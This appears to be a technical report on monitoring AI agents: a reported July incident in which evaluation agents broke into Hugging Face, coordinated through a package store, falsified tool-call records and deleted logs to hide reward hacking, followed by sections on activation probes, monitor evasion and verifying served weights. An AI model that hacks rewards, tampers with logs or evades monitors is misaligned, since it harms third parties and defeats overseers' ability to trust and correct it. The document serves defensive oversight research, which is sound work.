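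OpenAI's own logs did not initially connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began its response after a conventional security tool alerted it on 19 July to unusual calls to an identity service. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside platform, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and had seen the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package store. The companies had to compare their records to tell that they were investigating the same incident.

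OpenAI could have noticed earlier, because the evidence was in the records weeks before the attack and some employees had seen it. On 27 June a security tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a further compromise in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the messages between agents.

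OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of the models' reasoning text, which had concentrated on internal coding, to training and evaluation. It believes the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after the breach, when it already knew what behaviour to look for.

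Some questions remained open. Agents had exchanged files through other services, outside the copied message store. A large group of agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. The investigators also couldn't rerun the main model to test their explanations, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had to use AI agents for most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in API credits. The agents missed data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed. The usefulness of a complete log of a long agent run therefore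 depends on the tools for reading it, which are still unreliable.

### Integrity of the log

Investigators also have to consider whether someone has altered the records. Append-only storage accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones and their deletion, usually until a set date. This gives little protection if the person who runs the model server can turn the restriction off, so the log store needs its own administrators and credentials. The model server needs permission only to add entries.

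The July incident provides some evidence for this separation. Many agents wanted to hide how they had obtained an answer, because they wrongly believed the scoring program would read their transcripts. Some edited or deleted log files on the machines they were using. This did not affect the transcripts METR later received, because a different mechanism recorded them.

Separate storage did not stop agents from feeding false information into the log. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified the record of a tool call. In one, the command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" as its output. The agents had gained control of the software that executed their commands, so the results were already false when they reached the log. Append-only storage would have preserved them unchanged. The defence is an outside record of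 which commands ran, like the payment provider's records in the hotel example.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log from those transcripts. METR's account deserves more weight on what the transcripts contain, because it includes a count and a specific example. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

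Deletion was harder to assess. METR saw no agent succeed in erasing past entries from its transcript. But agents had obtained administrator rights on the system that ran the message store by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the store. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents materially changed the messages, but cannot rule it out. Sending a copy of each message elsewhere as it arrived would have removed most of the doubt.

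Gaps in a log can themselves be evidence if the operator can detect them. One way is to number the entries, so that a jump from 4,117 to 4,121 reveals three missing records. Another is to write a short entry at regular intervals, which distinguishes an idle agent from a broken recorder. (Hash chains, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, make later alterations detectable as well; a later section applies them to weights.)

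A gap in the logs doesn't prove tampering, because machine resets can also erase records. METR estimates that resets of the agents' machines erased 3–4% of their activity after they had discovered the message board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it had found messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. A reset had removed that period from both its memory and its transcript. Other messages appeared on the board between 30 minutes and 3.5 hours after their likely senders' transcripts ended, which suggests that those transcripts were cut short. Some agents tried to trigger a reset to clear their records. METR found no successful attempts, but a successful one would have erased some of the evidence that it happened.

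### The limits of reasoning text

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act, and this text is worth recording. Sisodia summarises a study by OpenAI researchers that used 13 evaluations and found that monitors did much better in nearly all settings when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Sisodia notes that the method depends on the model putting its reasoning into words.

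In the July incident, agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then continued. A list of commands would have shown only the attack. But readers can disagree about what the agents' text means. METR concluded that most agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, while OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR's automated analysis found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. Most had both motives, so identifying the main one requires judgement, and METR had no time to check the classifications closely.

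The absence of a thought from the reasoning text is even weaker evidence. METR's scans found very little reasoning about deceiving humans, but a model could act on such an aim without writing it down, because the text may not include every influence on the next action. One agent's reasoning included speculation about whether its thoughts were logged. A model that expects its reasoning to be read may write it differently. Training that rewards acceptable-looking reasoning could have a similar effect, which is one reason developers are wary of it. Some commercial API providers return only a summary of the reasoning, which further limits what their customers can check.

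Suppose the booking assistant's reasoning includes "No seats left on the 9th, so I'll look at the 16th." If the log shows that the assistant never searched for the 9th, the model had no such information and the stated reason is false, but the engineer still doesn't know the real reason. She might suspect a line in the system prompt that tells the assistant to favour cheap fares, and test it the same way as the hotel page's hidden text. If the wrong date appears in 30 of 100 reruns with the line and in one of 100 without it, the line contributed to the error, even though price never appears in the reasoning.

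## Reading activations while the model runs

A model's written reasoning may leave out whatever led to its next action, and some models write no reasoning. An operator with access to the weights can also read the model's activations, which it computes for every token regardless of what it writes. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs a score for some property, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack or whether the model is cheating on a task.

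### From activations to a score

Suppose the travel company wants to catch people who try to get other passengers' details from its booking assistant. An engineer starts by choosing a layer to read. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a layer from the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The engineer then collects example prompts, labels each one 1 (an attempt) or 0 (harmless), runs them through the model, and saves the activation vector for every token at that layer. With the largest models this step is a large project in itself, and Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes it for a model with a trillion parameters.

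A linear probe consists of a vector v, with one number for each coordinate of the activations, and a single number b. The score of token j, whose activation vector is xⱼ, is

sⱼ = v · xⱼ + b.

The simplest probe averages the token scores and converts the average s̄ into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s̄)).

The engineer's software fits the probe by adjusting v and b to minimise the average loss over the examples. The loss for each example is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the label. The model's own weights stay fixed.

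Real activation vectors have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough for an example. Let v = (2, −1) and b = −1, and take a message of three tokens:

| Token | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| list | (0.2, 0.6) | −1.2 |
| other | (1.5, 0.4) | 1.6 |
| passengers | (1.2, 0.1) | 1.3 |

The average score is 0.57, so p is about 0.64. If the label is 1, the loss is 0.45. If the label is 0, it is 1.02, and the next adjustment will push the score of such messages down. The last step is to set a threshold. At 0.5 the probe would flag this message, and at 0.7 it would let it through. (How to choose the threshold so that staff can cope with the alarms is a matter for the section on false alarms.)

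Probes take very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a safeguard that Anthropic built, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights, which is small for a language model, needs about eight billion, or some 21,000 times as many. The system can also discard each vector once the probe has scored it, which avoids the much larger cost of storing raw activations.

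To save computation, servers often keep the KV cache for a passage that many requests share, such as the system prompt, and reuse it instead of processing those tokens again. The skipped tokens produce no new activations in the residual stream, so a probe that depends on them will miss them unless the server has saved their probe scores with the cache.

### A short passage in a long context

Averaging works badly when the harmful part of a prompt is short and the rest is long. Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens, each with a score of 4, and every other token in the prompt has a score of −2. The average over a prompt of n tokens is −2 + 120/n, which is positive only if the request makes up more than a third of the prompt.

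An attention probe tries to avoid this by giving some tokens more weight than others. It has an additional learned vector q, and the weight of token j is proportional to exp(q · xⱼ). If q gives the harmful tokens an advantage of 5 in the exponent, each of them counts about 148 times as much as an ordinary token. That is a big help in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but 900,000 ordinary tokens still outweigh it. Taking the highest token score, or the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, gives a result that doesn't depend on the length of the prompt at all:

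| How the probe combines token scores | 50 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.40 | −1.88 | −2.00 |
| Attention-weighted average | 3.94 | 2.51 | −1.98 |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Highest single token | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a single accidental high score can raise an alarm. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 gets such a score. If these accidents were independent, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 1% chance of containing at least one, and one of 900,000 tokens would almost certainly contain one. A rolling average is less sensitive to isolated errors. A single accidental 6 among nine scores of −2 gives an average of −1.2, well below zero, so it takes several high-scoring tokens close together to raise an alarm.

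Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. To make long test prompts, they placed short requests among code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the harmful ones in a similar way, with the attack at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. They also tested the probes on conversations that began innocently and turned into attacks over several turns, and on similar conversations about security that stayed harmless.

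| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
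| Attention probe, switched to maximum after training | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack, as expected from the arithmetic. The paper says at one point that the attention probe raises too many false alarms on long inputs, but in these results it raised none and missed most of the attacks, which also looks like dilution. The moving average in the second row depends mostly on the last few tokens, because each new token counts for half of the running value. A single accidental 6 after a run of −2s would raise it to 2, which may be why the probe flagged three-quarters of the harmless security conversations.

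Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling attention probe for further work. Each of its ten heads, which are separately learned sets of weights, computes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows, and the probe takes the maximum over all window positions. Although it was trained without long prompts, it performed nearly as well as the probe trained with them. So did a design found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Both still missed more than a quarter of the multi-turn attacks.

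The probe's design affected its error far more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points. Choosing the best one on separate validation data reduced the overall error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, whereas switching from the plain averaging probe to the best design reduced it from 6.4% to 2.5%.

That overall error is a weighted average in which wrongly flagging ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as missing an attack. This weighting suits a company that serves mostly harmless requests, but a low overall error can hide a high miss rate. The selected probe had an overall error of 2.6%, yet it missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of them with an overall error of 2.0%. According to the paper's text, one of the probes outperformed all the language models,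 but in its main results Flash and Pro were slightly ahead of every probe. There is good evidence for the more modest claim that probes perform nearly as well as these models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

### Cascades

Because a probe is cheap and a language model is more accurate, it makes sense to use both. A cascade is a monitor in which a cheap check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. If a share r of requests goes on to the second stage, the average cost per request is

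cost of the probe + r × cost of the second stage.

The probe costs almost nothing to run, so the total cost is roughly r times the cost of running the language model on everything.

In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes interactions, meaning conversations with potentially serious consequences, and tested them on datasets quite different from the training examples. Their post *detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports that the probes did about as well as medium-sized language models with about a million times less computation, and that a cascade of the two did better than either alone. The post also describes errors. The probes rated a remark about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, presumably because of the word "emergency", while jokes about serious subjects lowered the score. Compared with labels from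 GPT-4o, the probes consistently underestimated the stakes. In a cascade, the operator can compensate by lowering the threshold, but the raw score would mislead a user who saw it.

The cascade for Gemini accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than with the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings they compared. Google DeepMind has since put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper describes the deployment as successful but gives no figures from live traffic.

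Anthropic has published more detail about its system, which is meant to stop jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company started with separate classifiers that read every exchange. It reported that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of inference. It then tried reusing the larger model's internal computations. These methods lost little performance on its test sets, and the best one added only about one layer's worth of computation.

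The later probe, by Cunningham and colleagues, reads all layers at once and produces a score after every token of the reply, so the system can stop a harmful answer before it is complete. Scoring every token makes training harder because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to ask for a weapon. With the ordinary loss, the shared question is labelled 1 in that conversation and 0 in the other, so training pushes its score towards 0.5.

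Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by weighting the loss at each position t by exp(zₜ/τ), divided by the sum of that expression over all positions. Here zₜ is the score at that position, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If a conversation has scores of −3, −2 and 2 and τ is 1, the weights are about 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%. Low scores on the harmless beginning of a conversation that later turns harmful therefore add almost nothing to the loss. If the probe gives one high score in a conversation that stays harmless, that mistake accounts for nearly all of the loss. During training they also average the scores over 16 tokens, for the same reason as in the rolling probe. In deployment they use a moving average, for which the server stores only one number.

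To compare this probe with two separate classifiers, they used about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, and set the probe and both classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. It did better than the smaller classifier and nearly matched the larger, which Anthropic had trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions, much as McKenzie's probe reacted to the emergency exit. Combining the probe's score with the larger classifier's worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two classifiers. This is probably because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifiers' scores, so it made different mistakes.

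The production system uses the probe for both purposes. The probe screens every exchange, and those above a threshold go to the Haiku classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier −3, the result is −0.8, so the classifier's score can outweigh a mildly positive score from the probe. The classifier can't catch an attack that the probe doesn't escalate, so operators set the probe's threshold low. If the probe escalates 98% of attacks and the classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%.

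In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, in which a monitor makes decisions but doesn't enforce them. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. That is about a third less than the 0.073% of production traffic that the previous generation refused in the paper's comparison of four systems. The paper also compares the 0.05% with a refusal rate of 0.38% from the 2025 paper on the first Constitutional Classifiers, which overstates the improvement. Two intermediate designs without probes refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

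The saving in computation is much larger. The final system adds 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation did. Cunningham and colleagues report that the 2025 system added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. If the previous generation in their comparison had about the same overhead, the final system adds roughly 0.8%.

There is less evidence that it resists attack better. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious vulnerability, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation, and five in 569,000 against the two-stage design without probes. At the two-stage design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find 1.7 vulnerabilities, so finding one doesn't show that adding the probe made the system more robust.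 It does suggest that the much cheaper system is no worse. Booth reports in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic now uses probes as live guardrails.

### Looking for cheating by the model

The probes for Gemini and Claude look for misuse by people. Probes can also look for misconduct by the model, such as reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about their test's scoring program were an extreme case of reward hacking.

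Goodfire, a company that develops and sells tools for interpreting models' internals, describes probes for this behaviour in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Its researchers used a simpler method than the fitting described above. They averaged the activations for short synthetic code examples with reward hacking, did the same for examples without it, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting vector serves as v. To check what it responded to, they searched ordinary internet text for the passages that scored highest. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-conversion program that hid information for itself in its output. These passages have little in common with code except the idea of cheating, so the vector probably doesn't just respond to a few programming words.

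Goodfire also measured reward hacking in three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent tests. It found the behaviour in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and the test. However, its description of reward hacking is broad enough to include copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests. Many people would not call a run dishonest just because the model mentioned that there might be hidden tests.

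### Combining concepts into rules

A single probe for "misuse" gives an analyst one number and no explanation. *GAVEL* (2026) proposes a more readable arrangement. Its detectors look for what the paper calls cognitive elements, which are smaller components of a model's behaviour, and logical rules state which combinations should trigger a safeguard. The travel company could have one detector for following instructions found in a document, another for making a payment, and a third for a customer's request to pay. A rule for the hotel-page attack would then be:

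following instructions from a document AND making a payment AND NOT customer asked to pay.

An analyst can read this rule and see which part of it caused a false alarm. She can also change it without training a new classifier, as long as the detectors she needs already exist. The authors hope that organisations will share elements and rules, as security teams share SIEM rules. A different model would need new detectors for the elements, even if the text of the rule stayed the same.

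Combining detectors with AND reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. If two detectors each recognise their concept 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a rule that needs both will fire in only 81% of the cases it should. The third part of the payment rule can also fail, because a detector that wrongly finds a request to pay will suppress a real alarm. Timing is difficult too, since the document may arrive thousands of tokens before the payment. *GAVEL* leaves better ways of catching violations that develop over a long period to future work.

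### Can activations reveal what the text does not?

Companies that sell probes, and some researchers, suggest that activations show things that no reader of the text could find. Taken literally, this can't be right for a model whose weights are known. The activations at position t are a function of the tokens up to that point and the weights:

xₜ = f(token₁, …, tokenₜ; weights).

Anyone with the weights and the complete transcript, including the system prompt, tool results and any hidden reasoning, could recompute the activations, apart from small numerical differences between runs. The activations therefore contain no information about the user's intentions, or anything else, that isn't already in the transcript and weights.

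Activations can make information in the input much easier to extract. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them takes work. Similarly, a model processing a disguised request may compute something close to "this is about attacking a database" in its middle layers. A linear probe can then read that result with one multiplication per coordinate, while a separate classifier would have to decode the disguise from scratch.

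This limits how early a monitor can predict misconduct. Suppose two customers have identical conversations with the booking assistant until one sends it to the hotel page with the hidden instruction. Before the page arrives, the activations are the same in both conversations, so no probe can tell which will end in an unauthorised payment. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* tested this with pairs of prompts that shared a beginning and found the model's states indistinguishable until the first differing token.

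The same paper measured how well probes on a Llama model could predict what the model would do next. It reports AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes identified the prompt's general subject with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than that of always guessing the most common outcome. Training on one subject and testing on another brought no improvement in five of six combinations. A probe that seems to predict bad behaviour may therefore have learned to recognise situations where bad behaviour is common.

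This concern applies to agents too. The post *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough* describes internal features that helped predict an agent's tool calls and their risk, including features for password changes and account permissions. Those subjects would normally be visible in the text too, and the post raises the possibility that such probes partly recover evidence already in the context. It leaves open whether they would catch failures that existing monitors miss.

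Goodfire has stronger evidence on reward hacking, where its probes caught cases that language models reading the chain of thought had missed. But the company was evaluating its own probes, and the result applies only to the language models it tested. A better text monitor, or one that also saw the agent's commands, might have caught those cases. A fair comparison would give both monitors the same transcripts and training labels, and put similar effort into each. Cunningham and colleagues came closest to this by training the probe and the separate classifiers on much the same data. The probe nearly matched the better classifier and made different mistakes, at a tiny fraction of the cost. That is a good reason to use probes alongside text monitors, whether or not probes detect anything hidden from text.

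The argument depends on knowing the weights. In the earlier example, somebody had secretly fine-tuned the model on one of two servers. Both servers might give the same answer to a simple question but compute different activations. A company that had only the transcript could not use that answer to tell the servers apart, but comparing their activations might reveal the change.

### When the model is updated

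That sensitivity to the weights becomes a problem when the company changes the model on purpose. A probe's vector v is tied to one model because each of its numbers applies to a particular coordinate at a particular layer. Those coordinates are partly arbitrary. An engineer could shuffle their order throughout the residual stream, rearrange the model's weights to match, and get a model that gives exactly the same answers. In the three-token example, swapping the two coordinates would change the token scores from −1.2, 1.6 and 1.3 to 0, −1.7 and −2.0. As a result, p would fall from 0.64 to 0.23, and the probe would now let the message through.

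Ordinary updates don't shuffle coordinates like this, but nothing ensures that a newly trained model uses the same coordinates as its predecessor, or even vectors of the same length, so it needs a new probe. Cunningham and colleagues analysed a probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations, but their production system protects Sonnet 4.5 and uses a probe on that model's activations. Fine-tuning, by contrast, usually starts from the old weights and changes them moderately, so an old probe may keep working, work slightly worse, or fail on exactly the kind of request that the new training covered. The published accounts of the Gemini and Claude systems don't establish how much accuracy probes typically lose after fine-tuning.

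A stale probe gives no error message. Its scores stay in the normal range, and if most traffic is harmless, a probe that has stopped recognising attacks is hard to distinguish from a working probe that has received none. Even without an update, a user may find wording that a probe misses, and a model trained against a probe may learn to keep the probe's score low.

The company can treat the probe as part of the model release, keeping a set of labelled prompts, including attacks, and running it through the updated model before any customer uses it. If the old probe now misses attacks that it used to catch, the engineer can collect new activations from the same prompts and fit v again. Fitting takes little computation, and she can reuse the labels, which are the expensive part. She also needs to choose the threshold again, since a score of 0.6 from the new probe may not mean what it meant before.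 The log entry for each score should also name the weights the probe was fitted to, because a low score is no evidence that a request was harmless if the model in service has different weights.

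## Checking that the intended weights are the ones running

A log entry that names the weights can be wrong, because it usually repeats what the server reported about itself. In the earlier example of two identical booking servers, somebody had fine-tuned one to recommend the more expensive train. Comparing each weights file with an approved copy is an easy way to look for that server and worth doing, but the GPU may not be using the file on the disk, and some replies may come from another machine.

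### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Two different files could share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256. If a 140-gigabyte weights file has the expected hash, the company can therefore treat it as identical to the approved one.

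The comparison is reliable only if the expected hash is also protected from tampering. If it sits in a text file next to the weights, an intruder who can replace the weights can also replace the hash. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, by the NSA and its partner agencies, recommends keeping the hashes in a secure vault or a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. It also recommends scanning models continuously for signs of tampering.

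A company that downloads somebody else's model also needs to know where the hash came from. A digital signature helps with this. The maker signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a signature format for models called OMS. The signature file contains a manifest, which lists every file in the release with its hash, and a single signature over the whole list. The manifest can cover the configuration, tokeniser and datasets as well as the weights, which is useful because a different tokeniser file can spoil a model's answers even if the weights are unchanged. According to OpenSSF's project page, makers can sign with an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, an existing signing system for open-source software. NVIDIA uses OMS to sign the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue.

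A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key approved exactly these files. It doesn't prove that the model is safe. Weights trained on poisoned data, for example, can carry the company's own valid signature. An intruder could also install last year's release, which has a valid signature and a weakness the company has since fixed.

To detect such a rollback, the company needs a reliable record of which release is current. It could enter the date and the hash of the approved weights in a hash chain, the same device that reveals altered log entries. An intruder who edited an old entry would have to rewrite every later one too, and any system that had saved the latest hash could detect the substitution. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, suggest a similar ledger of model checkpoints, built as a tree of hashes.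 Each system that uses the ledger would save the hashes it encounters and periodically check that they are still there, so an attacker would have to compromise many systems at once. (A model that keeps learning needs a new approved hash after every update, a problem for a later section.)

### From the file to the GPU

If a script hashes the file at 14:00 and starts the server at 14:01, somebody can swap the file in between. It is safer for the serving program to hash the bytes as it copies them into memory, and to exit if the hash does not match the expected value.

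Checking the weights again after they are loaded is harder because the server may split them across several GPUs, merge some matrices or round the numbers, so the contents of memory no longer match the file. An engineer can hash each block of GPU memory right after a verified load and compare later hashes with those. However, an intruder with full control of the machine could make the checking program return the old values, and the checks miss any change that someone makes and reverses between them.

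Memory can also change by accident. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lists hardware faults among the ways a model's computation can silently go wrong. The harm from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. For a weight of about 0.02, flipping the last fraction bit changes the value from 0.0200 to 0.0201, which will almost certainly make no noticeable difference. Flipping the top exponent bit changes it to about 7 × 10³⁶, which can ruin every calculation that uses the weight. A flip does less damage to a weight stored as a 4-bit integer, since it moves the weight by at most eight steps on a 16-value scale. But each group of these weights usually shares a scaling factor stored in a longer format, and a flip there affects the whole group.

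The standard defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit in a block and detect some larger errors. A rising number of corrections on one GPU is an early sign of a failing part, so an operator can log the count. Error correction doesn't protect against an intruder who writes new weights through ordinary software, because the hardware computes new check bits for whatever it stores.

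### Hardware attestation

An attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which code or data it has loaded. Some processors and GPUs contain a private key that ordinary software can't read. They can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the machine's administrator should be unable to inspect or alter. In a typical check:

1. The verifier, meaning whoever wants the assurance, sends the machine a fresh random number.
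2. The processor signs that number together with a hash of the program in the protected area.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and checks the random number to rule out an old statement.
4. The verifier compares the program's hash with the approved one.

The weights usually enter the protected area as data, after the processor has measured the program. The serving program therefore has to hash them itself and add the hash to the signed statement. A verifier who trusts the processor and has reviewed the program's code can trust the hash of the weights.

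Such a statement describes the machine only at the time of loading. If an attacker exploits a bug in the serving program an hour later, the hash of the original program is still correct. The statement also doesn't show that a particular reply came from the attested machine. To prove that, the machine would have to sign its replies with a key created inside the protected area. Sharif writes in an Internet-Draft (a working proposal for an internet standard) that no production system yet signs individual outputs in a way that ties them to a model version and its training data. The draft proposes a chain of signed statements from the training data to the output. Even with a complete chain, the verifier would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a model with a backdoor would pass every step if somebody had approved it.

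### What counts as the same model

These checks work best when "the same weights" means the same bytes. The table compares the checks on five changes for which that definition is too strict, too loose or irrelevant. The last column refers to replay, described below, in which a trusted copy of the model reruns logged requests.

| Change | Hash of the weights file | Later check of GPU memory | Attestation | Replay |
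|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion to lower precision | Yes for a converted file; no if the server rounds after loading | Only if the reference hashes predate the conversion | Only if the statement covers the precision setting | Usually, given enough tokens |
| Added adapter | No, unless the approved list covers adapters | Yes, if the check includes the adapter's memory | Only if the statement covers adapters | If the adapter affects the sampled requests |
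| Bit flipped in GPU memory | No | Yes, at the next check | No | If the damage exceeds normal numerical differences |
| Changed system prompt | No | No | Only if the statement covers the prompt | Only if the trusted copy uses the approved prompt and not the logged one |
| Request routed to another model | No | No | Only if replies carry a signature from the attested machine | If the sample includes such a request |

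A maker's signature on the original weights doesn't verify the quantised (lower-precision) file that people actually use, as *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points out. The paper proposes making quantisation reproducible, so that an independent party can repeat it and get a file with the same hash.

The paper tested this with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. A conversion's result can depend on whether the compiler fuses a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. A single compiler flag made the output identical on all the tested platforms, with negligible loss of quality, but in September 2026 the proposal to make it the default was still open. The person who converts the model would sign a manifest of the inputs, including the recipe for each group of weights and a hash of the "importance matrix", a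 file that guides the rounding. The hash is needed because an independent party could not recompute the file on the processors tested. This would establish that the conversion was honest, but the company would still have to test whether the rounded model answers well enough.

An adapter doesn't change the file of base weights, so a company that hashes only that file could miss the fine-tuning on its second server. A routing fault is even harder to detect with these checks, because every machine can hold the right weights while some requests go to the wrong machine, as in Anthropic's incident of August 2025. The system prompt isn't part of the weights, but it belongs in the manifest because a new instruction to favour expensive trains could do as much harm as new weights.

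### Inferring lineage without a trusted hash

Sometimes there is no approved hash to compare with. A team may have downloaded a model two years ago, fine-tuned it, converted it and kept no records. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes a tool from April 2026, the Model Provenance Kit, which estimates whether two models have a common origin. It first compares their architectures. If that doesn't settle the matter, it computes five signals from the weights:

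- the geometric relations between the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input
- the lengths of those vectors, which reflect how often words occurred in training
- the values in the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning barely changes
- the way the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer
- the cosine similarity between samples of weights from corresponding layers

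Cosine similarity, u · v / (|u| |v|), measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If three weights are (0.30, −0.20, 0.50) and fine-tuning changes them to (0.31, −0.18, 0.49), the similarity is 0.999. The similarity between large samples of weights from two independently trained models is close to zero, even when the architectures match.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. At a threshold of 0.70, it classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly, and the published precision and recall imply three missed relationships and one false match. According to Help Net Security, all four errors involved extreme architecture changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a four-layer model half as wide. The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised derivative.

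That last result also shows why the kit can't replace a hash. The tampered booking model is a fine-tuned derivative of the approved one, so the kit should report that the two are related, which is true but doesn't help the company find the tampering. The kit's first stage also classifies models with identical architecture specifications as related without looking at their weights, although the article warns that a configuration file can't show whether anyone copied the weights. The kit is more useful for finding out which licence applies to an undocumented model, or which known flaws it may have inherited, because it can search a database of about 150 base models.

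### Replaying requests

Replay tests the server's outputs rather than the weights stored on it. A trusted copy of the model processes a sample of logged requests, and the verifier compares the copy's outputs with the replies customers received.

The trusted copy takes the prompt and the served reply together and computes, at each position, which token it would have chosen next given the served tokens so far. If it wrote its own reply instead, a single different token would soon leave the two texts with little in common. A GPU can process all positions at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports throughput three to five times that of ordinary generation.

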